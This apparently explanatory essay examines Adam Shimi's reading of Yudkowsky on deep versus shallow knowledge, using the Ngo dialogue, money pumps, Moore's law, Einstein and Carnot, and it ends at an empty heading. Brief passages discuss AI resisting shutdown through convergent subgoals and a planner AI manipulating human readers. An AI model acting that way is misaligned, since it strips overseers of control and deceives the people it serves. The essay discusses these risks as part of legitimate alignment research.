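# Adam Shimi's Interpretation of Yudkowsky on Deep and Shallow Knowledge

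## What dispute was Shimi trying to clear up?

Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher, published the essay "Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge" online in December 2021. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want. Much of the field's literature concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across most kinds of thinking. Some researchers held confident views about how such systems would behave long before anyone could build one, and in the essay Shimi asks what sort of knowledge could support that confidence.

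Shimi had in mind the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expects AGI to end in catastrophe unless something very surprising happens first. In late 2021, MIRI published transcripts of Yudkowsky's online conversations with other researchers, the first of whom was Richard Ngo. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) introduced Ngo as a researcher on AI governance and forecasting at OpenAI and a former research engineer at DeepMind.

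Yudkowsky opened his first meeting with Ngo, on 5 September 2021, by calling alignment "really actually quite extremely difficult". Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looked very hard, but he was unsure whether people would ever face that version of the problem. He asked, for instance, whether an AI could become superhuman at proving theorems without acquiring goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was bound to underestimate how much proving theorems and pursuing such goals have in common, because he did not know the deep facts about reasoning that connect them. He added that he had never had much luck explaining those facts to anyone. Ngo could not inspect this claim, so on 14 September he questioned Yudkowsky about the theory behind it.

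### Expected utility and the money pump

That theory is expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which means choosing well given what one wants. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it, and a probability function assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is. For each option, the agent multiplies the two numbers for every outcome and adds up the products, then chooses the option with the highest total.

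Yudkowsky's own introduction to the subject, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), gives the example of someone who values an orange at two apples and a plum at half an apple. A stranger offers to take one apple and flip a fair coin, giving one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 apples, against 1 for keeping the apple. Both outcomes are worth more than the apple, so the trade is clearly good even without this calculation. If tails gave only one plum, the trader would end up with less than an apple's worth half the time, and the reason to trade would be the average value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 apples.

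The usual argument for choosing like this is that people who don't can lose money for nothing. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Gustafsson (2022) imagines a job candidate in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of pay, but prefers C to A, because the pay gap is large. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

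A candidate who knew the whole scheme beforehand could stop partway. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson replies by changing the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to leave contract A alone. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B, and if the candidate refuses that, C. The candidate reasons backwards. At the last offer, C would look better than A, so refusing B means ending with C. B looks better than C, so refusing to pay means ending with B. But A minus $20 looks better than B, so the candidate, with full foresight, pays for a contract that was free.

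The field calls agents that nobody can drain in this way coherent. Expected utility theory follows from four axioms, and the argument is weaker for one of them, Continuity, where Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump. A later critique, *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that the standard theorem deriving utilities from the axioms makes no reference to exploitation, so each axiom needs its own money-pump argument. Yudkowsky's forecast also depends on his expectation that whatever training makes an AI good at many new problems will, roughly and by default, make it weigh outcomes by multiplying their value by their likelihood.

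### What Ngo asked and what Yudkowsky answered

When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion on 14 September, Ngo began with one of Yudkowsky's old forecasts. Around 2008, Yudkowsky had put great weight on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and uses the gains to improve it further. Deep learning then produced powerful systems without it. Ngo took this as a warning about relying on one powerful abstraction. Yudkowsky answered that his argument had been correct about its own subject, but other things had happened first. He accepted Ngo's reply that such an argument becomes incorrect when it depends on the unstated assumption that nothing else will get in the way.

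Ngo next asked what a human being's utility function ranges over. Yudkowsky said that Ngo would have to do homework exercises to understand the concept as Yudkowsky did, but that he did not know how to prescribe them. One set might involve taking agents whose choices supposedly cannot fit expected utility and working out how to pump money from each, a few dozen times. Critics later took this to mean "trust me". Ngo then offered the example of an agent that turns down money out of a sense of honour. Yudkowsky replied that either honour helps the agent along a path to some destination, or it is not the kind of thing that optimisation for other outcomes would produce.

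That reply helps explain why Ngo wanted predictions. Gustafsson observes that if outcomes can be described as finely as one likes, any sequence of choices counts as rational, because some description will always make it fit the axioms. He prevents this with a rule about which outcomes count as distinct. Yudkowsky offered Ngo no such rule, and because his theory can accommodate honour after the fact, he needed some other way to show that it excludes anything.

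So Ngo asked which predictions people had derived from expected utility theory before knowing the outcome, and whether its successes in economics were important evidence. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because creatures that evolution had shaped to run around the savanna also went to the moon. Ngo repeated that he wanted successful advance predictions. Yudkowsky said these are rare because people have usually made shallower predictions about the same things already. He gave the example of evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. An imaginary sceptic called Simplicio objects that this is common sense, not an advance prediction. Yudkowsky's answer was that no other theory of the mind specifically predicts it, and that Simplicio forgets how easily a universe without evolution could have contained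 organisms that crave rolling down hills. He said expected utility theory likewise predicts that people want some things more than others, and that someone whom a regulation stops from making money will look for a way around it.

Ngo did not deny that old data count as evidence, but he worried that people misjudge how well a theory fits them. People cleverer than either him or Yudkowsky had badly overestimated how well an elegant theory fitted existing data, and roughly the only reliable safeguard he knew of was to make predictions that could fail. He also thought that deep theories tend to prove useful in places nobody expected, as probability theory did with the central limit theorem. In comments under the transcript, he wrote that asking him how expected utility theory is wrong about AI was like asking how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy. Money flows and markets can be turbulent,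 but outside a few artificial settings nobody can say exactly what is being claimed. Novel predictions would let someone who doesn't already grasp Yudkowsky's abstraction tell whether it is a precise idea or an evocative metaphor.

Yudkowsky argued that theories do not all fit the past equally well if one derives their consequences validly. In his view, general intelligence offered only two major data points, natural selection and human beings, and anyone who declined, out of modesty, to reason from them would end up forecasting from some unstated theory instead. He compared the situation to being lost in a forest, where a person still tries to work out which way is north but walks with less confidence than a map would justify. He said he would be blunter if this were thermodynamics and someone had proposed a perpetual motion machine. In the comments he added that Ngo was holding two kinds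 of idea to the same standard. Newton's theory of gravity had to make predictions about planets, whereas the sensible question about calculus was whether planets move in a way it describes. Ngo answered that he needed to know that the abstraction made sense before asking whether AGI would resemble it.

Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed more than their tone suggests, since both allowed that known facts can support a theory. They disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had drawn his conclusions correctly, and Ngo seems to have the stronger argument on this point. Nearly any account of human behaviour implies that people want some things more than others, so observing that they do does little to support a forecast about machines. Yudkowsky asked readers not to report any single reply as his main argument, because what he says depends on where the other person is stuck. He may have had a better answer for a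 different questioner.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, came closest to meeting Ngo's demand. A bacterium can often turn substance A into B and also B into A, and running both reactions at once wastes energy, much as the candidate's trades wasted money. Wentworth predicted that, at any given moment, every substance in the cell can be assigned a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its products. He had seen no data on this and offered it as a true advance prediction. Ngo welcomed it and asked for more like it. Even if the prediction proved correct, it would be about metabolism, and extending it to AGI would need a separate argument.

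### Why Shimi cared

Shimi had been working on a more general form of this problem. In his October 2021 essay "On Solving Problems Before They Appear", he asks the reader to imagine curing a disease that does not exist yet, so nobody can collect data on it or test a drug against it. He argues that alignment was in the same position because the systems researchers worried about did not exist yet.

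Shimi calls a way of producing knowledge an epistemic strategy. Scientists model some part of the world, derive a prediction and check it. Engineers try a solution, see it fail and try again. Shimi claims that these strategies lose their usual guarantees in alignment research, though he does not tell researchers to give them up. Results from testing today's systems apply to future ones only by an analogy that itself needs defending, and the first serious attempt with a dangerous system might be the only one. He concludes that researchers have to take strategies from wherever they can and say which one they are using.

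Shimi takes most of his examples from theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot do efficiently. One example is smoothed analysis. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for a large class of optimisation problems, takes exponentially long on its worst inputs but runs fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by averaging the running time over small random changes to each input. The worst inputs are so isolated that a slight change is enough to avoid the slowdown. Shimi reads the argument about convergent subgoals the same way. According to that argument, most goals give a capable agent reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. On his reading, goals without this feature exist, but they are so isolated that designers would struggle to find one.

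Shimi also borrows the idea of reduction. Someone who can't run five kilometres can't run a marathon either, and likewise a proof that one problem is hard also applies to any harder problem. Goodhart's law holds that optimising hard for a proxy measure pulls it away from what it stood for. Some object that human values keep changing, so there is no fixed target for the measure to drift from. Shimi replies that a moving target should be harder to hit than a fixed one, and if so, the difficulty carries over. He admits that people dispute whether it is harder.

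The third borrowing matters most for the dispute with Yudkowsky. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in a reasonable time. Nobody knows whether the two are equal, but complexity theorists have proved that three families of technique cannot settle the question on their own. These results are known as barriers, and an expert can use them to quickly reject the many attempted proofs that do nothing to get around them. Shimi gives the same role to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's competence does not determine its goals. It rules out any argument that a clever enough AI will behave well merely because it understands what people meant.

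### From a comment to an essay

Shimi's first reaction to the dialogue, in a comment under the transcript by Ngo and Yudkowsky, largely takes Ngo's side. Yudkowsky had treated Ngo's questions as a demand for displays of humility. Shimi thought Ngo was asking something about method, namely which ways of thinking Yudkowsky was using and why he expected them to reach the truth. The main fault he found, with Wentworth as well as Yudkowsky, was that they "don't give a way of showing it wrong". Wentworth had written that a failure of his bacterial prediction would probably reveal some unknown function in the cell, which to Shimi sounded like a theory that survives its own failures. (Wentworth replied that finding no such function would count heavily against it.)

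Shimi believed that Yudkowsky and Wentworth had internal models that let them see at a glance why an alignment proposal would fail, and he wanted such models for himself. But complexity theorists have written down the barriers in their field, with proofs that anyone can check. Shimi asked for Yudkowsky's models in a form that others could stress-test, much as physicists need to understand general relativity thoroughly before they can go beyond it. He allowed that the models might just be very hard to put into words.

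The December essay is Shimi's own attempt to explain Yudkowsky's ideas. He estimates that about 70% of it is quotation, with passages from 2007 onwards alongside the recent dialogues. He deliberately avoids criticizing the ideas and looks for the best explanation that still fits Yudkowsky's words. Yudkowsky, Ngo and Wentworth commented on a draft, which makes a gross misreading less likely but doesn't mean they endorsed the essay. Shimi describes the result as the highest lower bound he could set on the strength of Yudkowsky's argument. A flaw in the reconstruction may therefore be only a flaw in Shimi's reading, and he tells readers to defer to Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky says the essay misses the point.

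## What separates deep knowledge from shallow knowledge?

Yudkowsky told Shimi, in a comment on the draft essay, that he uses the word "deep" for two different things. One, which Shimi calls deep knowledge, is a theory that people can hold, together with the ways of reasoning that go with it. The other, which Shimi calls deep cognition, is a pattern of thought that Yudkowsky expects to find inside an AGI. When Yudkowsky told Ngo that proving theorems has a lot in common with pursuing goals in the outside world, he was using what he took to be deep knowledge to make a claim about deep cognition. Shimi sees a link between the two, but he says he doesn't understand it well enough to write something that would convince both himself and Yudkowsky, so he mostly leaves deep cognition aside. This limits what his essay can show, because explaining why a theory deserves trust doesn't establish that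 an AI will think as the theory describes.

### Trends and their causes

Shimi looks for a definition in Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI would set off an explosive growth in intelligence. Hanson reasoned from the long-run record of economic growth, which he saw as a sequence of exponential phases. He kept asking what Yudkowsky meant by "deep" and "surface" reasoning. Shimi prefers the word "shallow" to "surface".

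Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with Moore's law, which in the version he used says that computing power doubles every 18 months. Human engineers design the chips, so the rate presumably depends on how fast they think. Anyone who extends the curve into a period when much faster machines design the chips assumes that the trend will survive a change in its causal generator, the process that produces it. Yudkowsky accepted extending the same curve from 2008 to 2015. The trend could still fail, just as house prices had recently stopped rising without any great change in how the market worked, but he wouldn't have bet against it. Whether Moore's law counts as shallow knowledge therefore depends on which changes someone extends it across.

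Someone who knows only the trend also has trouble telling when the process generating it has changed. Shimi's example is a restaurant dish that was excellent on each of the last 20 visits. Since then the kitchen may have changed its meat supplier or its cook, or the customer may be coming at a different time of day. Any of these could spoil the dish, and the customer can't tell from 20 good meals which ones matter. A customer who knew that the dish was good because of its seasoning could ask about the seasoning, but would then be predicting from a model of the kitchen rather than from past meals.

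Moore's law is an awkward example for Yudkowsky. One reader of the 2008 debate pointed out that engineers already used computers to design chips, and relied on them more with each generation, yet the doubling time had not shortened. As the easy improvements run out, each generation takes more machine help to keep the pace. The reader admitted that nobody had foreseen this, and concluded that people should plan by the graph. Yudkowsky replied that at a million times human speed, ten years would hold ten million years of thought, while extending the graph would give chips only about a hundred times faster. He then said he didn't know how to take the disagreement further. His reply is persuasive for such an extreme case, but part of the generator had been changing for decades while the curve held, so applying his criterion requires judging which changes are large enough to matter.

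The Lucas critique is a better example, because the trend did break. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, takes it from the economist Robert Lucas. The Phillips curve described a trade-off in which higher inflation went with lower unemployment. Economists had observed it while the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve stopped trying, in order to push unemployment lower still, employers and employees came to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. When Lucas wrote in 1976, the United States was beginning to suffer from both high inflation and high unemployment. Lucas argued more broadly that inflation and unemployment are not fundamental enough for the relation between them to stay fixed when policy changes. In 2008 Yudkowsky had struggled to think of a historical case in which extending a trend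 and reasoning about its causes gave conflicting answers. The Phillips curve is such a case, though a single case can't show which method is usually right.

### Three kinds of problem

Yudkowsky recommends causal models for only some problems. When people can predict each part of a problem precisely, he thinks they can calculate a result that nobody has seen before, as engineers can plot a moon rocket's path before its first launch. He calls this the strong inside view.

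Yudkowsky recommends the outside view, forecasting from how similar cases turned out, when there are many such cases and people tend to be optimistic. In experiments, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they estimate how long it will take, and picturing the details makes their estimates worse.

When something new changes the underlying causes, Yudkowsky expects the outside view to also fail, because people will only argue about which past cases are similar. He then recommends the weak inside view, in which the forecaster pictures the causal process and draws loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the considerations lean heavily to one side.

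Yudkowsky admitted that this scheme was to some extent "an argument produced after the conclusion". It also can't settle his dispute with Hanson, because it covers what to do after sorting a problem into a group, but not how to sort it. Hanson treated advanced AI as a possible next entry in a long series, whereas Yudkowsky thought it was something new. But when Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern broke, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, told Shimi that he didn't think Hanson had used the outside view, if the term means forecasting from a class of similar cases.

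### Why the conclusions are qualitative

A causal model can show which way something will change without showing by how much. Suppose that chip performance doubles every 24 months, and that AI engineers who work ten times as fast as people take over the research. If research is the only bottleneck, the next doubling takes 24 ÷ 10 = 2.4 months. If half of the cycle is factory construction that does not speed up, it takes 12 + 12 ÷ 10 = 13.2 months. The speed-up is tenfold in the first case and less than twofold in the second, but a forecaster who can't tell which model is right can still say that chips will improve faster. This is why Shimi expects deep knowledge to yield qualitative conclusions. It narrows the possible outcomes, but rarely enough to pick out a figure.

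A qualitative conclusion can still be shallow. Yudkowsky criticises people who plan to test an AI for bad behaviour and correct whatever they find. He thinks this could appear to work while the AI is less capable than people and fail once it is more capable, so the plan wrongly assumes that a pattern will continue after the process producing it has changed.

Yudkowsky holds that almost any reasonable causal model would have Moore's law speed up once AIs did all the research. Two changes to the example show how much depends on the models a forecaster considers. Suppose first that the next doubling takes ten times as much research as the last one. If research is the only bottleneck, the fast AI engineers need 24 months, as people did before, while people would now need 240. The curve looks the same even though the AI engineers have made a large difference. Yudkowsky's forecast compares them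 with human engineers facing the same problems, so it would still be correct, but nobody could confirm it from the curve. The second change comes from a commenter in 2008, who suggested a different causal model. In this model, companies improve chips because they have to stay ahead of competitors, so an AI without competitors might run on its original chips for a hundred years. Progress could then slow down even though the engineers had become much faster.

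AI research may have a bottleneck like factory construction, since experiments need computing power as well as researchers. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that recent progress rules out the strongest views of this bottleneck, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow research later.

By late 2026 AI was doing part of the work of AI research, so people could begin to compare the forecast "things should speed up" with evidence. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict unseen code after the first stage of training. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. But in October, Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini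 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some components. Neither result establishes a cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes OpenAI's jump to two years of ordinary human research and a delayed increase in the scale of training, and calls this the null hypothesis to beat. At Google DeepMind, AI could have contributed without producing an overall acceleration if its help offset problems that were getting harder. METR's separate assessment of Anthropic bears more directly on the cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the gain. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*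 (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that attribution.

### Objections from Hanson and from a reader

Hanson objected that abstractions need a link to the historical record, or at least to some other data, because otherwise he could not see how anyone could place much confidence in them. He had earlier proposed checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth rates, and Yudkowsky wrote that the idea had never occurred to him. Another participant complained that a forecast without a date can't be refuted, because its author can always say that the event hasn't happened yet. Yudkowsky replied that he could not just invent a date.

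Yudkowsky's 2013 report partly answers Hanson. Yudkowsky proposes that each side write down curves showing how much further progress an investment in thinking brings, then state which curves history has ruled out. He expected this to produce a few yes-or-no answers, including that AI would improve explosively. The proposal accepts Hanson's principle, since it would use the historical record to choose between the models. But Yudkowsky also warned that the exercise would be ambitious and easy to get wrong, and a plan for a test can't support much confidence until somebody carries it out.

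A reader of Shimi's essay thought some of Yudkowsky's own arguments were shallow. Some people hope to make AI safe by having it only write plans, which humans can read before carrying them out. Yudkowsky had answered that such a planner is one line of code away from being a "Big Scary Thing", and is therefore liable to be scary in many ways. The reader compared this to arguing that a loaded gun must be dangerous in many other ways because a single pull of the trigger can make it kill. A causal model of a gun would explain which operations are deadly and why.

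A second reader replied that a shallow presentation can rest on deeper ideas. This reader argued that an AI that models people well enough can act through the people who read its plans, much as it could act through robots. The first reader wasn't convinced, because searching for plans that would work if carried out is different from searching for plans that would work if shown to a human. A third reader asked how anyone would train the planner. Rewarding plans that sound effective would produce effective plans that people find repugnant, while rewarding only plans that look acceptable would encourage the AI to manipulate whoever reads them. The first reader accepted this as a legitimate concern and the kind of "deep" argument they found persuasive, but thought it might have a solution. The complaint about Yudkowsky's wording seems fair, since his one-line version left out the process that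 would make the plans dangerous.

### The assumptions behind extrapolation

An extrapolation can fail in several ways, one of which is a change in the causal generator. In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, written while he worked at the AI alignment company Conjecture, Shimi (2022) listed six assumptions that scientists and engineers often make without noticing. His reasons for doubting them mostly concern strong optimisation, meaning a system's power to push the world towards particular outcomes.

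| Assumption | What it lets people do in other fields | Why Shimi doubts it in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | Design for a known range of forces or attacks | Only the laws of physics limit how much an AI could optimise |
| Direct access | Experiment on the thing itself | The systems that worried researchers did not exist in 2022 |
| Iteration | Try something, watch it fail and try again | A single failure could be catastrophic |
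| Relaxed ergodicity | Estimate future behaviour by averaging over what a system might do now | Strong optimisation makes improbable outcomes probable |
| Closedness | Study the thing in isolation | A strong optimiser can use whatever the simplified model leaves out |
| Newtonian reaction | Predict an intervention's effect from the force applied | An optimiser may reach the same result by another route |

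Relaxed ergodicity is the closest of these to Yudkowsky's point about Moore's law, because it also treats present behaviour as a guide to the future. Shimi illustrates closedness with attackers who get around a cipher by measuring a processor's power consumption, which the designers had left out of their mathematics. His example for Newtonian reaction is cancer, where blocking some of a tumour's signalling pathways may lead it to adapt and use the others.

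Each of these difficulties also occurs in other fields. Geologists and archaeologists, for example, can't directly observe the events they study either. Shimi thinks alignment stands out because all six assumptions are in doubt at once and their failures compound. Without a bound on optimisation, for instance, nobody can say how bad a failed first attempt would be. And if researchers can't safely learn from failed attempts, they have to start work before the systems exist.

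Shimi wants anyone who relies on one of the assumptions to argue for it. He doesn't insist that they all fail, although he reports that Conjecture expects each of them to break by default. Most of his reasons apply only to an AI with enormous power over the world, so they are weaker objections to extrapolating from today's systems to slightly stronger ones.

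## Where does deep knowledge come from, and how could an outsider check it?

A causal model can be wrong, so anyone who trusts one before its forecasts come true needs a reason. Shimi looks for Yudkowsky's reason in two essays about Albert Einstein, from 2007 and 2008, and says he completely misunderstood the first one.

In that first essay, Yudkowsky argued that Einstein had good grounds for believing general relativity, his theory of gravity, before anyone had tested its new predictions. Shimi concluded that general relativity was the deep knowledge. He changed his mind after reading the second essay, *Einstein's Speed*, in which Yudkowsky describes Einstein studying the known laws of physics, learning what they have in common, and using that to predict the next one. For example, Einstein thought that nobody in a closed room should be able to tell whether the room was accelerating or the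 rest of the universe was accelerating the other way. Shimi now thinks the deep knowledge consists of constraints like this, which Einstein applied to find general relativity.

Shimi suspects that he first chose general relativity over the principles behind it because experiments had confirmed the theory and the principles were vaguer. He thinks people can make the same mistake about thermodynamics and evolutionary biology. On his reading, Yudkowsky cares less about these theories than about the principles that led to them. Expected utility theory doesn't fit this pattern well. Shimi cites it as an example of deep knowledge that is fully formal, but he doesn't identify a more basic principle that led to it, as Einstein's constraints led to general relativity.

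### Most of the evidence comes before the test

Yudkowsky's argument for trusting such constraints starts from the number of theories a scientist could have proposed. Suppose a million hypotheses are equally likely, so the odds on any one of them are 1 to 999,999. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds. Raising one hypothesis to a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, multiplies its odds by 111,111 and takes log₂(111,111) ≈ 16.8 bits. Raising it from 10% to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, multiplies its odds by 36 and takes only another 5.2 bits. A scientist who rightly gives one hypothesis a 10% chance has therefore already collected about three quarters of the evidence needed to reach 80%.

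The proportion depends on the number of hypotheses. With a trillion, the first stage takes 36.7 bits and the second still takes 5.2. With a hundred, the first stage takes only 3.5 bits, which is less than the second. Yudkowsky therefore limits the claim to large answer spaces.

Shimi points out that a random guess deserves no such credit. A hypothesis picked at random still has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The calculation applies only if evidence has ruled out enough rival hypotheses to justify the 10%, and a scientist can feel that this has happened when it hasn't.

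Yudkowsky thinks Einstein probably had enough evidence to be nearly certain of the right theory, since it is unlikely that he had exactly enough to notice it and no more. A reply to Yudkowsky, *the history of light*, argues that this was true only of theoretical physics between roughly 1915 and 1975. In that period, physicists required a theory to have certain symmetries and to be renormalisable (roughly, they could remove the infinities from its calculations), which left few candidates. If so, noticing an idea comes close to proving it only in a field with unusually strict constraints.

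### Compression and the deletion test

People can invent constraints as easily as hypotheses, so Shimi needs a way to tell good constraints from bad ones. He judges them by compression. A principle deserves trust if it is much simpler than the knowledge it came from and people can still derive most of that knowledge from it without adding special assumptions. One of his examples is Noether's theorem, which links every continuous symmetry in the laws of physics to a quantity that stays constant. If the laws don't change over time, total energy stays constant, and if they are the same everywhere, total momentum stays constant.

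Moore's law is short too, but it only summarises data. Someone who lost the figures for one year could read them off the curve, but couldn't use it to work out why chips improved at that rate.

Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part Of You* suggests testing knowledge by asking what a person could work out again after forgetting it. A program that only stores "seven plus six equals thirteen" as a fact needs a human to type it back in after it is deleted, but a program that can add recovers it at once. Yudkowsky thought he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again if he forgot every proof of it, but he was less sure he would notice the theorem if he forgot it entirely. Each further deletion leaves less to work from, and Shimi expects that someone who keeps imagining them will reach the few principles that generate the rest.

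The same essay explains why this matters in practice. A shepherd counts sheep by dropping a pebble into a bucket when a sheep leaves the fold and taking one out when a sheep returns. An apprentice who only copies the routine won't know what to do after accidentally dropping in an extra pebble.

The test is less reliable when the person taking it already knows the answers, because they can easily add a small assumption that produces those answers. Shimi forbids ad hoc additions, but he also thinks a good principle can be slightly wrong in ways that don't matter. Here he follows Yudkowsky, who trusts a complicated argument more when a simple version, such as "Smart minds build even smarter minds", gives mostly the same answers. Shimi concedes that allowing this imprecision can sound like ad hoc adjustment. He gives no rule for telling the two apart, and relies on scientists and mathematicians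 being fairly good at recognising simplicity.

### What Einstein did between 1912 and 1915

In Yudkowsky's telling, Einstein sat in his armchair and thought about how he would have designed the universe. He made no mistake that needed further experiments to correct, and he used the orbit of Mercury only to verify an answer he had reached by other means. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly over time, and Newton's theory left 43 arcseconds of that shift per century unexplained. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.)

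The computer scientist Scott Aaronson corrected this account in the comments. He wrote that Einstein took a long detour from 1913 to 1915, and that apparently one of the main reasons he abandoned it was that his equations gave a shift for Mercury too small by a factor of two. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

Historians have reconstructed the detour from notebooks and letters. *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury*, by the editors of Einstein's collected papers, traces his interest in Mercury back to a letter of 1907. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, describe how Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann considered and rejected nearly correct equations in 1912–13. Einstein and Grossmann published a different theory in June 1913. Einstein and his friend Michele Besso worked out its implications for Mercury, and it accounted for only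 18 of the 43 arcseconds. Einstein kept the theory anyway, and in 1914 he thought he had shown that no other equations would meet his requirements.

His confidence collapsed in the autumn of 1915. In September he found that the theory failed his own requirement that the forces people feel in a rotating system should count as gravity. In October he found a flaw in his argument that no other equations would work. He published new equations on 4 November and changed them twice in the next three weeks. On 18 November, a week before he had the final equations, he derived the full 43 arcseconds. The last change did not affect that figure, so he could not have used Mercury's orbit to tell which of the two versions was right.

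This history counts against Yudkowsky's story, but Aaronson's correction needs adjusting too. Einstein had the bad figure for Mercury for two years before he gave up the 1913 theory, and the failures he found in September and October came from calculation, not new experiments. Yudkowsky may therefore be right that Einstein could recover from his mistake without new data. But he was wrong to suggest that the reasoning went smoothly, since Einstein had rejected nearly correct equations because of his constraints. Later in life, Einstein himself encouraged the armchair version by saying that only a purely formal principle could have led to the equations. Janssen and Renn call such statements highly misleading.

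Yudkowsky's own example of a constraint is also false as he states it. Einstein wanted to make all motion relative, including acceleration. Janssen and Renn call that goal illusory because not all states of motion are equivalent in general relativity. A false constraint can evidently help a scientist find a true theory, so the theory's success is weaker evidence for the constraint than Shimi's account suggests.

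When a reader brought up Aaronson's correction, Shimi agreed that Yudkowsky had probably overstated the case. But he still thought Einstein must have narrowed down the possible theories enormously, since Einstein found the right one among millions of possible formulations by checking a couple of numbers. *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015) supports him. In 1915 nobody had observed black holes, gravitational waves or the expansion of the universe, and physicists had not even thought of most such phenomena, so Einstein couldn't have worked backwards from them.

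The reader accepted that Einstein had narrowed the search, but pointed out that going from thousands of theories to four still leaves a 3 in 4 chance of picking a wrong one. Raising one of four equally likely candidates to 80% takes log₂(12) ≈ 3.6 bits. That is little evidence compared with what it took to get down to four, but a researcher who can't get it can't settle on one theory. Einstein had evidence from Mercury's orbit, and he could also discard any theory in which objects fall away from each other. The reader thought that people working on AI safety lacked comparable evidence.

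Mercury also shows how a fact that everyone already knows can support a new theory. According to *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022), Einstein's method for calculating the orbit in November 1915 was virtually identical to the one in his manuscript with Besso. The method gave the wrong figure with the 1913 equations but the right one with the 1915 equations, and Einstein could not adjust anything in the new theory to make it fit. This is good support for Shimi's view that rederiving old knowledge counts as evidence, but it depends on the calculation being strict enough to give a wrong answer.

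### Carnot's useful mistakes

Shimi discussed a second case in a later essay about Sadi Carnot, the French engineer whose 1824 book founded thermodynamics by showing that the work an engine can get from heat is limited. He relies on *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, by the philosopher of science Norton (2022), which traces Carnot's reasoning to two sources that physicists later abandoned.

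One was the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid that nothing could create or destroy. The other was a general theory of machines, such as winches and waterwheels, that Carnot's father Lazare had published in 1783. Lazare started from collisions between perfectly hard bodies, which lose some motion at each impact. He concluded that a machine wastes least when its parts never strike each other suddenly, and he described the best motions as ones that could also run backwards. Sadi replaced impacts with temperature differences. On his account, an engine wastes least when heat passes only between bodies at almost the same temperature, a process that can also run backwards.

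Carnot's proof relies on reversibility. He imagined an ideal engine that produces work as heat moves from a hot body to a cold one, coupled to a copy that runs backwards and uses that work to return the heat. If some other engine could produce more work from the same heat, it could drive the backward copy and have work left over. The pair would keep producing work from nothing, which Carnot held to be impossible, so no engine can be more efficient than the ideal one. Shimi had expected the theorem to explain why perpetual motion is impossible, and was surprised to find that Carnot had assumed its impossibility.

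Norton calls the caloric theory a "fortuitous error". A fluid that an engine can't use up has to go somewhere, and this led Carnot to treat the cold body as an essential part of the engine. Carnot's result survived when later physicists decided that engines turn heat into work, though they needed a further law to complete the argument. The analogy with Lazare's machines also fails at an important point, because a frictionless winch can turn steadily while its weights balance exactly, but no heat flows between bodies at the same temperature. The historian Renn, in *Standing on the Shoulders of a Dwarf*, describes general relativity in similar terms, as a triumph of Einstein and Grossmann's erroneous theory of 1913.

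A rival book shows how much Carnot had compressed. Thomas Tredgold's *The Steam Engine* (1827), which became a standard work, goes through the components one at a time. Tredgold tabulated the properties of water, alcohol, turpentine and other liquids, and concluded that water was the best for making steam. Carnot's argument implied that the choice of fluid does not affect the maximum possible efficiency.

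Carnot's reasoning survived the theory of heat in which he had stated it, as one would expect from Shimi's distinction between deep knowledge and finished theories. But a reader in 1824 would have struggled to tell that reversibility would outlast caloric. Shimi notes that the founders of modern thermodynamics did not take up the work until 25 years later.

### Studying only the winners

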